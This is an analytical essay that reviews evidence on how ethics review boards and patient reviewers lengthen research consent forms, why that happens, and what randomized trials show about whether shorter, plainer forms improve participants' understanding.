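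Local boards could refuse any wording they considered unsafe or unclear, but these figures show that they used this power mainly to rephrase. The errors they introduced are more serious. In Albala's department, reviewers had failed to catch existing mistakes, whereas in these trials the review process added mistakes to forms that another body had already checked.

*Local Institutional Review Board (IRB) Review of a Multicenter Trial* (Ravina et al., 2010) found fewer changes per form in a Parkinson's disease trial, where 37 of the 42 sites used their own boards. According to the summary in *Literature Review* (Check, 2021), the boards made 5.2 changes per site to the consent form. The forms became longer and their reading level rose, but no board made a substantive change to the protocol. The reviews cost $107,544 in fees and labor.

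The difference between 5.2 and 46.5 changes is mostly due to what the researchers counted. Ravina and colleagues included only changes that affected the meaning. About 15 percent of the changes in the study by Burman and colleagues did so, or roughly seven per form, so the two studies agree fairly well.

Ravina and colleagues, whose study is subtitled "local costs without local context", also sorted the changes by content. Institutions' standard language accounted for 76 percent, and information specific to the trial for the other 24 percent. Standard language would be the same for any community and any trial, so most of the changes did not draw on a hospital board's knowledge of the community it serves. That knowledge is one argument for local review.

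A larger study, *Consent form heterogeneity in cancer trials* (Koyfman, Agre and colleagues, 2013), examined 197 consent forms used at seven academic institutions for 56 trials run by cooperative groups, which are networks of hospitals that test treatments together. The groups' own forms averaged 13 pages and a grade 9.4 reading level, while the versions approved by local boards averaged 17 pages and grade 10.3. Burman and colleagues also found an increase of 0.9 grades.

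Koyfman and colleagues compared the two sets of forms as groups, without matching each local version to its original, so a trial open at many of the seven institutions could count more heavily among the local forms than among the originals. This probably matters little for length, where the gap is four pages, but it makes the size of the change in reading grade less certain.

Others besides the local boards made these forms harder to read. The National Cancer Institute had published a consent template at an eighth-grade reading level, according to *Templates don't ensure copy is easy to read*. If the cooperative groups started from it, their forms rose 1.4 grade levels before any local board saw them. Some of that rise may have been unavoidable, because the template had blanks where the real forms had to name drugs and side effects.

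In *IRBs tie up study with informed consent changes* (2009), Dolly Katz, an epidemiologist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who sat on the agency's own board, describes seeking approval from 36 boards for a study that interviewed foreign-born people with tuberculosis. A third of the boards agreed to rely on the CDC's review. The others sent many requests to change the consent forms, but none to change the protocol or the hour-long questionnaire. One board wanted to change "We are asking you to be in a study" to "We are inviting you to be in a study". Others asked for language that applied only to clinical trials, though this study was not one.

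Accepting local versions would have meant more than 700 separate documents, since the study needed three kinds of form in ten languages. Katz turned down most of the requests and explained why, and all the boards eventually approved the same set of forms. This is one frustrated researcher's story, but it suggests that the boards did not consider most of their own edits necessary for approval. Katz suspects that other researchers usually accept such edits because they leave the task to a junior colleague who just wants the form approved. If so, many of the changes that Burman and colleagues counted may have been optional too.

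Local review also leads to very different forms for the same study. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001) compared the approved forms from 16 institutions in a trial of ventilator settings for patients with acute lung injury. The forms' reading levels ranged from grade 8.2 to 13.4. Every institution used the same protocol, so the complexity of the treatment can't explain the five-grade gap.

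Required content varied as well. Only three of the 16 forms contained all eight basic elements that federal regulations then required. Six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. These 25 omissions were about a fifth of the required items, even though reviewers can check this part of a form against a list. The boards also differed on consent itself. One waived the requirement, and five allowed researchers to obtain consent by telephone.

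Local investigators and boards had both worked on the forms, so the finished versions don't show who left out the missing elements. They do show that board approval meant different things at different hospitals, so a patient's chance of getting a complete form depended on where the ambulance went.

A central board can apparently produce difficult forms on its own, so keeping local boards away does not ensure simple ones. In SPRINT, a large US trial of blood pressure treatment, 61 percent of sites used a board that served more than one site. Their forms averaged a grade 13.4 reading level, while those from boards serving a single site averaged under 13, according to *The impact of central IRB's on informed consent readability and trial adherence*. The difference is small, and these are again comparisons of finished forms.

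### Changes made before submission

Before-and-after studies start from the text researchers submit, which may differ from what they would have written if nobody would review it. At the New Orleans board that Gartel and colleagues describe, for instance, forms arrive with the required boilerplate already in them, so comparing them with the approved versions does not show the boilerplate as the board's contribution. The four extra pages in the cancer forms may be closer to the full effect of boilerplate, because the cooperative groups wrote their versions without any one hospital's template.

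Good effects can disappear from the comparison in the same way. A researcher who expects the board to check the risks may describe them properly in the first draft, leaving the board nothing to correct. This could explain some of the gain in accuracy that *The Evolution of Consent Forms for Research* traced over two decades. It is also unclear why 44 forms passed unrevised in North Carolina. Their writers may have learned what the board wanted, or the reviewers may not have read them closely.

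Before-and-after studies thus miss both help and harm, and they can't show which is greater. An ideal comparison would use forms that nobody expected a research board to see. Hospitals' consent forms for ordinary surgery come close, because surgery outside research doesn't need the board's approval. Goldstein and colleagues cite two analyses from 1980. Grundner found that four of five surgical forms from the Los Angeles area were as hard to read as a scientific journal, and Morrow found that research forms from five national cancer trial groups read at the level of an academically oriented journal. On the usual Flesch scale, that would make the research forms slightly easier. Five institutions on each side are far too few to credit the boards with the difference, but the comparison shows that unreviewed forms can be very hard to read too.

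### Review by patients and carers

Most board members are professionals, so perhaps people who resemble the participants would make better editors. FAST-R (Feasibility and Support to Timely Recruitment for Research), a London service, has tried this since 2011. It pays trained mental health patients and carers to comment on study documents before the researchers apply for funding or ethical approval. Such documents had room for improvement, since Ennis and Wykes (2016), in *Sense and readability*, scored 522 information sheets from British mental health studies and found an average reading level of grade 9.8.

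*How to make study documents clear and relevant* (Jilka, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) compared 99 documents before and after FAST-R review. About half were information sheets, which explain a study to possible participants, and 29 were consent forms. The reviewers asked for changes to all but two of the documents. On average, the number of jargon terms per document fell from 1.68 to 0.98, and the length rose by 154 words, to 1,353. The average Flesch–Kincaid grade did not change significantly. By that formula, 58 documents became harder to read, 29 became easier and 12 stayed the same. Six documents that had been above the grade 8 limit met it after review, but three that had met it no longer did.

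The drop in jargon is weaker evidence than it seems. A word counted as jargon if the reviewers had called it jargon or said it needed explaining, so a lower count mainly shows that researchers took the reviewers' advice. It doesn't show that other readers would have had trouble with the same words.

Jilka and colleagues also ran a small test on eight information sheets for which the researchers had made at least 75 percent of the suggested changes. Eight FAST-R reviewers each read the old and new versions of one sheet they had not seen before, without knowing which was which, and six preferred the new one. If they had chosen at random, six or more would have preferred the new version about one time in seven. The reviewers had the same training and probably similar tastes, and the sheets were those on which the service had had the most influence. The test is therefore weak evidence that a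 document can become clearer while its reading grade stays the same.

In a less encouraging follow-up, *The impact of patient involvement on participant opinions of information sheets*, Hudson, Jansli and colleagues (2023) asked outsiders to rate information sheets from before and after FAST-R review. The raters were 15 mental health patients who had never taken part in research and 21 people who had never used mental health services. Each rated three randomly drawn sheets on 11 questions about matters such as language and data protection, and neither the raters nor the researcher in contact with them knew which versions they had. Overall, the reviewed sheets did not get significantly better ratings on any question.

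Patients rated the reviewed sheets higher for ease of language, structure and the feasibility of the study, while the other group rated them lower. The patient reviewers may have improved the text for readers like themselves, which would be a good result for mental health research. But the overall difference in pattern between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, and the sample included only 15 patients.

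The study could also have missed a modest improvement. Nobody saw both versions of the same sheet, so differences between the studies added noise to the ratings. Some scores also had little room to rise. On data protection, for example, patients gave an average of 4.70 out of 5. Even so, these raters resembled prospective participants much more closely than the eight FAST-R reviewers did, so their judgments deserve more weight.

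As with FAST-R, readers' edits did not affect the score of a consent form for a study of Gulf War illnesses, described in Applied Clinical Trials. Focus groups made seven significant changes to the investigators' version, and none of these changes affected the result of an independent readability analysis. Lay reviewers often ask for a better order or a missing fact, which formulas ignore. An unchanged reading grade is therefore weak evidence that review did nothing, whether the reviewers are patients or board members. But the fact that formulas miss such changes doesn't show that the changes improved the form.

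The FAST-R documents grew longer because reviewers wanted to know what the procedures involved, whether participants would be paid, what would happen to their data, and how likely the side effects were (for example, "one person in 100"). Much of this information could help a participant, unlike a change from "asking" to "inviting". But even useful additions lengthen a document. The two reviewers who preferred the older sheets in the blind test did so partly because those were more concise, and participants in the follow-up study found overly long documents daunting.

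## Why review adds text and seldom removes it

Hospital boards and panels of patients have both tended to lengthen the documents they review. Board members, researchers and lawyers have proposed many explanations, but there is little evidence for most of them. In *Barriers to Change in the Informed Consent Process*, Hallinan, Forrest and colleagues (2016) found 19 publications since 2000 on what stops sponsors, boards and hospitals from improving consent. Only seven contained new data, and the rest offered opinions or recommendations. Nobody seems to have measured how many words each cause adds to a form. The explanation that fits best is that reviewers and institutions can get into trouble over a missing sentence but face almost no consequences for an unnecessary one.

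### Required elements

The federal list of what a form must contain has grown over fifty years. Glantz (2025), in *Informed Consent Forms for Research with Human Subjects*, counts six basic elements in the 1974 rule. There are now nine, plus nine more that apply where relevant.

New elements can't explain most of the growth in length, though. Albala and colleagues counted eight basic elements in 1974, not six, and by their count the list did not change between 1978 and 2002. Even by Glantz's count, the list has gained only three elements since 1974. Meanwhile, the forms in the department that Albala and colleagues studied became several times as long.

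A consent form can also meet legal requirements without being long. The federal rules on publicly funded sterilization include a form that Glantz describes as one page long, in simple terms and with nothing extraneous. The regulators had to write this form themselves and kept it short, although sterilization is easier to explain than most drug trials.

Regulators have found it harder to remove requirements than to add them. In 2011 the federal health department proposed removing some content from consent forms and limiting the length of certain parts, according to *IC experts advocate improvements to process* (2011). But the revised rule added a ninth basic element and an opening summary, and it doesn't limit total length. Glantz asks why only the opening has to be concise. In *Qualitative assessment of proposed visual key information pages for informed consent*, a research staff member expected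 these pages, which are meant to help readers, to slow down review because they are "literally adding another page".

### Fear of lawsuits and audits

Many people who work with consent forms think that institutions use them mainly for legal protection. Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist who directs Columbia University's master's program in bioethics, told Undark (2024) that drug companies and universities often want the forms to be legal documents. *The Ethics Police?* (Klitzman, 2011) draws on 46 long interviews with board chairs, administrators and members. At one hospital, at least, the pressure came from outside the board. The board's chair mentioned a hospital representative who objected to a statement on injury compensation that the board had been happy with.

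In Dolly Katz's tuberculosis study, several of the 36 review boards wanted the consent form to include wording that would release their institutions from responsibility for unexpected injuries. The study only asked people about their illness and treatment, and Katz says in *IRBs tie up study with informed consent changes* that the government had repeatedly told boards that minimal-risk studies need no injury language. Some of the requested wording may have been unlawful, since federal rules forbid exculpatory language in consent forms.

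The fear of lawsuits seems out of proportion to the danger. Glantz, who has sat on review boards, says that participants very rarely sue researchers or institutions, and that a signed form doesn't always protect against those who do. In *Bynum v. Magno* (2000), a federal court in Hawaii found that a patient who had signed a form still had a case to argue. The patient alleged that the doctor had spent only three minutes explaining the procedure.

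Legal protection does not seem to require a long form. In 1969 Haskell Karp agreed to receive an artificial heart if surgery failed, though nobody had ever implanted one in a human. He signed a form of about 180 words. After he died, his widow sued, and witnesses gave conflicting testimony about what the surgeon had told him. The appeals court called the form the best evidence on that point, though not necessarily conclusive. Liability can therefore explain why institutions want a signature better than it can explain why they want 20 pages. Their lawyers may believe a longer form is safer, and they lose little by acting on that belief.

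Audits may matter more than lawsuits. Glantz argues that institutions keep signed forms to satisfy federal auditors, who have focused on individual words and phrases. Klitzman suggests that boards differ partly because federal officials have audited or shut down some of them. But boards at medical schools under federal investigation wrote plainer templates than boards elsewhere, so regulatory pressure doesn't have to produce worse text. The effect probably depends on what the inspectors look for.

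### Standard and copied text

Boards commonly require boilerplate that averages 463 words at an eleventh-grade reading level, according to earlier studies cited by Emanuel and colleagues. The 21 approved forms in *A Booklet on Participants' Rights to Improve Consent for Clinical Research* had a median length of 7,841 words, so boilerplate of average length would be only about 6 percent of a form that long. Judging by these figures, boilerplate makes forms harder to read but accounts for little of their length.

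The result is different under a broader definition that covers text on participants' rights and other general matters. In the same 21 forms, that text had a median length of 3,449 words. Much of it probably came from sponsors, whose forms already contain standard wording before a hospital adds to them. The researchers replaced all of it with a 1,423-word booklet, so more than half of the general text may have been unnecessary. Government templates can be long too. Glantz notes that the template for the National Institutes of Health's own research hospital is 15 pages long before anyone adds details of a particular study.

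Standard text persists partly because boards protect it, though it is usually untested. Emanuel and colleagues report that many boards insist on their boilerplate even in forms that researchers have rewritten to test whether people understand them better.

People also copy text by accident. The National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project, a network that runs cancer trials, collected the signed consent forms of more than 130,000 patients and compared local versions with its own templates. Relias Media's *QA program checks consent form accuracy* reports that one review found serious anomalies in 10 percent of forms. Some misstated the risks and benefits, and the network then had patients go through consent again. Walter Cronin, one of the network's directors, partly blamed boilerplate that local boards had required, but also word processing, because staff sometimes pasted in whole paragraphs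 from unrelated studies. Katz also suspected that the boards' requests for clinical-trial language came from clerical staff who hadn't understood her study.

These accounts show that copying causes errors, but not how much of a typical form's length comes from it. The network's anomalies also included omissions as well as additions.

### Blame for what is missing

A reviewer can more easily show that a form is missing something than that a page is unnecessary, because the regulations list what a form has to contain. Federal inspections check compliance with those regulations. The cancer network's staff, who were unusually thorough, also looked for departures from a standard. They even told hospitals when a form lacked a witness's signature that the local board had asked for.

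Boards seem to treat risks in the same way. Morgan, a critic quoted by Kusterbeck, says boards demand details of "every conceivable risk" while discouraging researchers from describing possible benefits. If a participant is injured, people will check whether the form listed that risk, but there is no similar record of a participant who stopped reading on page 12.

This explanation is mostly inference, since no study has counted how often boards get into trouble for omissions and how often for length. It also has to account for the department where forms understated serious risks for at least fifteen years with the board's approval. Omissions there evidently brought little blame at first. If federal oversight later became stricter, as Albala and colleagues suspect, that pressure could explain why the forms became both more accurate and longer.

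The letters boards send researchers to request changes may also favor additions. Clapp, Gleason and Joffe (2017), in *Justification and authority in institutional review board decision letters*, analyzed letters from American boards and found that the boards often gave no reason for a required change. Many comments were replacement boilerplate, procedural instructions or demands for missing information. A researcher who gets no reason can't judge whether the change is worth a reader's time, and can't easily suggest a shorter way to achieve its purpose.

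Arguing also takes a lot of time. Katz estimates that she spent hundreds of hours answering the boards, mostly about consent wording. Few researchers would spend that long defending a paragraph when they could accept the change in a minute.

### Who reviews the form

Perhaps reviewers leave difficult text alone because it isn't difficult for them. Most have professional training, and *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009) found that medically trained reviewers played a much larger part in board meetings than community members did. One publication in the review by Hallinan and colleagues reported that board staff lacked training in plain language.

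However, some reviewers do try to take the reader's place. One told Lidz and colleagues about imagining that the form was for the reviewer's own mother, and asking whether she would understand it and know what she was getting into. This is sensible, but the reviewer still has to guess the answer, and nobody has tested how well board members predict what readers will find hard. Expertise also can't fully explain the added length, because the patients and carers who reviewed British study documents made them longer too.

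Lack of expertise may also contribute. A lawyer on one board told Lidz and colleagues that he or she could not judge the medicine and so concentrated on whether the consent form described the study and its risks fairly. Any board member can comment on a sentence in the form, but few can question a dose or a sample size. This would help explain why the boards in Katz's study changed the form but not the questionnaire.

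It is less clear how much of this editing happens at the meeting. Lidz and colleagues initially reported that boards spent less time than expected on consent wording. Their later analysis found that members raised consent in nearly every review, and Paul Appelbaum, a co-author, spoke of a "perhaps excessive focus" on it, according to *Are IRBs discussing the Common Rule?*. Both can be true if members mention consent often but briefly. The boards' staff, whose work Lidz and colleagues describe as highly rule-bound, may request many of the changes before or after the meeting.

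Another explanation is that each reviewer adds a point and nobody considers how much they add in total. This seems doubtful within a single board, because members other than the chair and the assigned reviewers seldom joined the discussion at the meetings. It is more plausible where several bodies review the same form. In the review by Hallinan and colleagues, local review of multisite trials was the barrier to better consent that publications mentioned most often, and it also lengthened forms in the before-and-after comparisons. Katz thinks local review also weakens responsibility, because no board is really responsible when 14 boards share the job.

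But a form can become long without passing through many hospitals' boards. The cooperative cancer groups' forms averaged 13 pages before local boards saw them. Advarra, a company that runs review boards for profit, approved a 23-page form that Undark examined.

### Little feedback from readers

A board that approves a bad consent form may never find out, because boards rarely test forms on participants. Researchers can't easily switch to another board, since institutions often steer them to the in-house one. The think tank IFP argues that this arrangement, together with funding that hides what boards cost, protects boards from pressure to perform well. Klitzman notes that researchers have no outside body to appeal to.

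Sponsors need people to enroll, but they may have little reason to object to long forms. Six of the studies that Hallinan and colleagues reviewed suggested that the standard form made essentially no difference to whether people joined. Three found signs that some people decide before the consent discussion takes place. If so, shortening the form would do little for recruitment.

Participants' opinions are also a poor way to detect problems with a form, because readers who don't notice that they have misunderstood something won't complain about it. In the satisfaction studies that Hallinan and colleagues examined, almost all the patients had agreed to join a trial, so anyone the form had put off was missing. Patients' satisfaction depended more on whether they believed they understood the research than on how well they did when tested. Similarly, 93 percent of the people who read Emanuel and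 colleagues' 21-page form felt well informed, though on average they answered only 66 percent of the questions correctly.

*Lessons learned obtaining informed consent in research with vulnerable populations* reports interviews with staff at community health centers who had used an 11-page consent form for a study of medical records. The form came from a required template and had a grade 6 reading level, two grades below the local standard. Several staff members still found it too hard for their patients, and one thought its length misled people about how risky the study was. The boilerplate wasted time and could also mislead patients, who could reasonably take 11 pages as a sign of danger.

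### An illustration of the reviewer's incentive

A small model shows how these causes could work together. It is an illustration, and every number in it is invented except the reading speed. Suppose a reviewer is deciding whether to add a sentence to a form. Let *p* be the chance that leaving it out will lead to blame, *B* the trouble this would cause the reviewer, and *c* the reviewer's own cost of adding the sentence. The reviewer adds it when

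*p* × *B* > *c*

Suppose one omitted sentence in 1,000 leads to a complaint or an audit finding that takes 100 hours to deal with. Each omission then creates an average of 6 minutes of work (100 hours ÷ 1,000). Adding the sentence takes 2 minutes, so the reviewer adds it.

The formula leaves out the reader's time. At 238 words a minute, the adult reading speed that Emanuel and colleagues used, a 20-word sentence takes about 5 seconds to read. We can't expect a reviewer to refuse a possibly useful warning just to save someone 5 seconds. But if the reviewers make the same decision 40 times, they add 800 words, which take each reader about 3 minutes and 22 seconds, or 28 hours in total for 500 readers. The reviewers spent 80 minutes on the additions and avoided 4 hours of expected trouble.

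The 28 hours might be well spent, because a sentence about a risk of suicide is worth far more than 5 seconds to someone with depression. But the reviewer would make the same decision about a sentence that helps nobody if leaving it out could bring the same blame.

The model also shows why reviewers keep text they wouldn't have added themselves. Suppose leaving out a sentence would cause trouble only once in 10,000 times. The expected blame for leaving it out is 36 seconds, less than the 2 minutes needed to add it, so the reviewer wouldn't add it. But if somebody has already pasted the sentence in, deleting it takes effort and exposes the reviewer to the same expected blame with no benefit, so it stays. Copied text and old boilerplate could therefore survive even when nobody would choose to write them today.

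Real reviewers are less selfish than the model assumes, and the one who thought of a parent reading the form is an example. The model also doesn't explain the many edits that only rephrase a sentence. It measures the burden on readers only in time, which probably understates the harm of long forms, because a reader who gives up halfway misses the rest, including sentences that mattered.

Some boards do remove text, usually when someone there has a reason to. At the New Orleans board that Gartel and colleagues describe, the consent reviewer is responsible for removing redundancies, so any that remain are that person's mistake. A board can also have more influence with sponsors than a researcher has. According to Senft, quoted in *IRB reins in complicated, unwieldy IC forms*, sponsors usually refuse an investigator's request to cut text but are more willing to negotiate when the board of a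 nationally ranked hospital sends the form back as too complicated.

### The general case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, think the problem goes far beyond consent forms. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that laws requiring one party to inform another rarely improve people's decisions. They blame the politics that produce such laws, the incentives of those who have to disclose, and readers' limited ability to use what they are told. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

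If they are right, deleting the 40 sentences would save everyone three minutes but wouldn't help anyone decide. Some evidence on consent suggests this. In one study that Hallinan and colleagues reviewed, patients who had read the form agreed that it helped them understand the research, but said they would have made the same decision without it.

In *The Censor's Hand* (2015), Schneider also argues that the review system itself does more harm than good, because research is seldom very dangerous to participants, while review delays, distorts and sometimes prevents studies whose results could save lives. He objects that boards exercise great power without clear rules, fair procedures or accountability. The interviews and decision letters partly support the complaint about procedure, since researchers often got no reasons and had no outside appeal. They can't show whether boards do more harm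 than good overall, because that would require an estimate of the injuries boards prevent, and nobody has a validated way to measure how well boards protect people.

Critics have disputed the claim that disclosure fails in general. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Bubb, in *TMI?*, a review of their book, writes that the best design for disclosure remains to be determined. His position seems the more careful one on consent forms, because the failure of a bad form is only weak evidence that a good one would fail.

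Glantz agrees with much of the diagnosis but still considers it essential to inform participants fully. He would abolish the standard form and record the conversation instead. His history of the form also suggests a purpose that Ben-Shahar and Schneider may undervalue. Regulators required written forms because researchers had lied to participants, so a form can serve as a commitment that others can check, even if many participants never finish reading it.

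### When longer is better

Added text sometimes corrects a real omission. The forms that left out suicide or seizures needed another sentence, and so did the vaccine trial forms that didn't tell people on placebo whether they could get the vaccine later. Ten percent of the cancer network's forms were seriously faulty, which also suggests that reviewers have plenty of errors to find.

Participants, too, may want more detail. Two of the studies that Hallinan and colleagues reviewed each reported complaints that consent documents contained too little information and complaints that they contained too much, so a form of any fixed length will disappoint somebody.

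Emanuel and colleagues give a better idea of which details people want. They randomly assigned 334 American adults to read a 21-page, 14-page or 3-page form for the same stroke-prevention trial, as if they were patients. Three percent of those who read the longest form wanted more information on the trial's procedures, compared with 9 percent for the middle form and 15 percent for the shortest. On privacy, 14 percent of those who read the longest form wanted less information, compared with 2 percent for the shortest. These readers were healthy and had no real decision to make, and most were content with what they got. But their answers suggest that a board could usefully ask for more about what will happen to participants and make room for it by shortening the privacy section.

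## Whether shorter and plainer forms are better understood

Since 1969, researchers have run randomized trials of how well people understand different consent forms. People have usually understood shorter and plainer forms about as well as standard ones, or better. But most of the large improvements come from experiments in which people read a form alone and had no real decision to make. When people were deciding whether to join a real study, and staff also explained the research, the differences were mostly small.

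### Three forms for one stroke trial

The readers who told Emanuel and colleagues that they wanted more about procedures and less about privacy were taking part in a comprehension test. The team started from the drug company's 21-page form. They made a 14-page version by removing repetition, shortening sentences, putting the risks into tables and adding timelines of clinic visits. A health literacy firm then replaced difficult words, such as "reimbursed", which became "getting paid back". The 3-page version followed a summary template that the FDA had drafted and also had tables and timelines.

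The 334 participants read their form on a screen. Each page had a timer to encourage them to read all of it, and they couldn't return to earlier pages. They then answered 14 questions from memory, including one on randomization, the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment.

| | 21-page form | 14-page form | 3-page form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading grade | 10.7 | 5.97 | 5.3 |
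| Average share of questions correct | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew the most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Answered correctly on randomization | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |

People who read the 14-page form got about 11 questions right, nearly two more than those who read the original. Readers of the 3-page form, which was the shortest and had the lowest reading grade, got only half a question more than readers of the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also did significantly worse on three questions than readers of the 14-page form, probably because the 3-page form explained some topics too briefly or left them out. A shorter form or a lower reading grade therefore doesn't necessarily mean better understanding.

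People who read the 3-page form seemed to learn more about two important things, the most common risk and randomization. They averaged half a question more correct than people who read the original, and the questions on those two topics account for about 0.4 of that difference. On the other 12 questions the two groups did almost equally well, although the 3-page group had 5,700 fewer words to read.

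Emanuel and colleagues changed the wording, layout and length together, so their trial can't show which change helped. They expected the 14-page form to do better, but they did not preregister the trial, and the same team edited that form and chose the questions. They also did not correct for testing many questions separately. The improvement on randomization (p = 0.017) would not remain significant after such a correction, while the one on the most common risk (p < 0.001) would.

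It is also unclear whether the 14-page form helped the readers who most need plain language. The researchers say it neither improved nor worsened comprehension among less educated and minority participants, but only 36 people with a high school education or less read it, so the trial could have missed a benefit for them.

### The START trial

The largest randomized comparison in real research found no improvement in understanding with a shorter form. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* took place within START, a study of whether people with HIV should begin treatment at once or wait. Researchers randomly assigned 77 sites to a standard form and 77 to a concise one, across 21 countries. The standard template had 5,927 words and the concise one 1,821, but both contained all the required elements of consent. Right after signing, 4,229 participants answered a survey.

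The main comprehension question was how the study would decide who started treatment early. The researchers wanted to rule out a drop of 7.5 percentage points or more in correct answers with the concise form. The share who answered correctly was 82.0 percent with the standard form and 80.2 percent with the concise one. After adjustment for differences between sites, the concise form was 0.75 points ahead, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.7 points behind to 5.2 ahead. A large benefit from the concise form is therefore about as unlikely as a large harm. The median score across all 16 comprehension questions was 13 in both groups.

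In both START and the stroke-form trial, total comprehension stayed about the same when the form was much shorter. The concise START form was 69 percent shorter than the standard one, and the 3-page stroke form was 81 percent shorter than the original. The trials' results differ on whether a rewritten form can raise comprehension, but START was a weak test of that because its reading grade fell only from 10.3 to 9.2. Both START templates were above the grade 8 limit that many US boards set. The researchers found it hard to simplify the wording further because the sponsor and review committees worried about compliance and about giving participants too little information.

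### Why the results differ

Conversation is probably an important part of the explanation. START participants could talk to staff before signing, and at nearly half of the sites, explaining the study took an hour or more on average. Someone who has discussed a study for an hour may understand how it works even if the form describes it badly.

Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed randomized trials of 54 attempts to improve consent and pooled the results of 11 trials of revised forms. To combine tests of different lengths, they expressed each gain in understanding in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Revised forms produced a gain of 2.23 standard deviations in simulated studies but only 0.57 in real ones. The gain was 2.60 when no staff member was present and 0.33 when one was.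 The gains of 0.57 and 0.33 could both be due to chance.

These figures come from very few real trials, and the larger figures are hard to believe. A gain of 2.23 standard deviations would put the average reader of a revised form ahead of almost 99 percent of the comparison group, if scores followed a bell curve. The raw scores do not show so large an effect. Nishimura and colleagues list scores before and after revision for 18 simplified or redesigned forms, and the median gain was 3.5 percentage points. The 14 forms in simulated studies gained between 0 and 22 points. The four in real settings gained between 1 and 3 points, and none of those gains was statistically significant. Only three of the 18 forms gained more than the 14-page stroke form, which gained 13.6 points.

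One of the four real trials, by Coyne and colleagues, also suggests that START would not have found a large benefit even with plainer wording. It tested a form with a grade 7 reading level and a new layout on 207 cancer patients who were deciding whether to join actual trials. The average comprehension score rose only from 69 to 72 percent.

The participants differed too. The stroke-form trial used healthy volunteers from a survey panel, while START enrolled people with HIV, who had much more reason to ask questions. START also surveyed only people who had agreed to join, and they may understand a study better than those who decline. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* found that patients who declined to join a Swedish prostate cancer trial rated their own understanding lower than participants did on every item.

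Education made far more difference in START than the choice of form. Among participants who had not finished high school, 73 percent answered the randomization question correctly, compared with 93 percent of those with postgraduate education. At sites that always mailed the form before the visit, 86 percent answered correctly, compared with 78 percent at the other sites. The researchers did not assign sites to mail the form, so the sites that did may have been better organized.

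Local edits may have made the two START forms more alike, since every site needed its own committee's approval. But the researchers asked sites and committees to change as little as possible, so this is probably a minor factor.

Differences between the tests may matter more. The START question on randomization offered five answers, including "a random method like flipping a coin". Choosing that answer is easier than explaining why a study would assign treatment by chance. *Trial participants’ self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets* reports that people often have a basic grasp of randomization through analogies, such as picking names out of a hat, but few fully understand it and its purpose.

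Researchers also lack a good standard test of understanding. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026) reviewed 148 studies in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*. They found only three instruments with high-quality evidence that they measure understanding well, and the most widely used questionnaire was not one of them.

*Improving Translation and Cultural Appropriateness of Spanish‐Language Consent Materials for Biobanks* tested two versions of a consent form for donating samples and found similar comprehension scores, 13.3 out of 15 with the traditional form and 12.8 with the simplified one. Several people got the question on personal health benefits wrong because they thought that learning about a treatable disease would be a benefit. Their reasoning was defensible, so the score slightly understates what they understood.

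### Length and wording tested separately

*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms* (Matsui, Lie and colleagues, 2012) comes close to isolating the effect of length. The trial was part of a real genetic study in Japan that recruited people at a health checkup. The researchers mailed an 11-page form to some neighborhoods and a 5-page form to others. The short form had about a third as much text but the same vocabulary level, type size and illustrations.

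People understood the short and standard forms about equally well. Among those who had read at least half of their form, recall differed significantly on only two of 12 statements. People given the short form did better on one about privacy, and those given the standard form did better on one about whether participants might receive their own results. The results were very similar when people who had read less were included. Of those invited at the checkup, about 72 percent of people given the short form agreed to join, as did 73 percent of those given the standard one. People's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with what they could recall.

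More information can also help. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarizes a 1998 review by Edwards, which linked fuller information to greater awareness that a trial was research, that joining was voluntary and that participants could withdraw. This may be another reason the 3-page stroke form did worse than the 14-page one.

*A Booklet on Participants' Rights to Improve Consent for Clinical Research* tested three sets of consent documents for an imaginary trial on 282 hospital patients in New Zealand, each of whom received one set. The first was a standard form. The second kept the study description but replaced the general text on participants' rights with a booklet. The third also used the booklet and simplified the study description. Patients didn't know they would be tested. Staff returned 3 to 24 hours later, collected the documents and handed out a questionnaire.

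Patients given the standard form answered 52 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 62 percent in each booklet group. The clearest gain was on questions about rights, with 49 percent correct in the standard-form group and 64 and 61 percent in the booklet groups. On questions about the study itself, patients scored 55 percent with the standard form, 60 percent with the booklet and the original description, and 64 percent with the booklet and the simplified description. The differences on the study questions could be due to chance.

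The improvement therefore appeared mainly in the part that had been rewritten for every booklet reader. The booklet was less than half as long as the text it replaced and lowered the reading grade from 16 to 11. Grade 11 is still three grades above the usual limit, so a form can become easier to understand without passing a board's readability test. But a third of the patients never completed the questionnaire. Completion was highest with the simplified form, and older patients were more likely to drop out, so the groups that finished may not have been fully comparable.

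### How many people read the form

Plainer wording helps only people who read the form. In the Japanese study, among those who joined, 35 percent of people given the standard form had read none of it before the checkup, compared with 31 percent of people given the short form. Only 21 percent had read all of the standard form, and 26 percent all of the short one. Cutting the text by two thirds had little visible effect on how many people read it, although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Among people who had read at least half of their form, those given the short one were no less likely to call it longer than necessary (38 percent, compared with 34 percent for the standard form).

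The New Zealand patients reported reading more. Those given the standard form said they had read 79 percent of the study information and 75 percent of the text on rights, in an average of 22 minutes. At 238 words a minute, that is enough time for about 5,200 words, less than two thirds of a typical standard form in that trial. Patients given the simplified form and booklet spent 17 minutes, enough for about 4,000 words, and their documents had only about 3,100. If the patients' estimates are roughly right, people set aside about 20 minutes for reading, and only the simplified documents could be read comfortably in that time.

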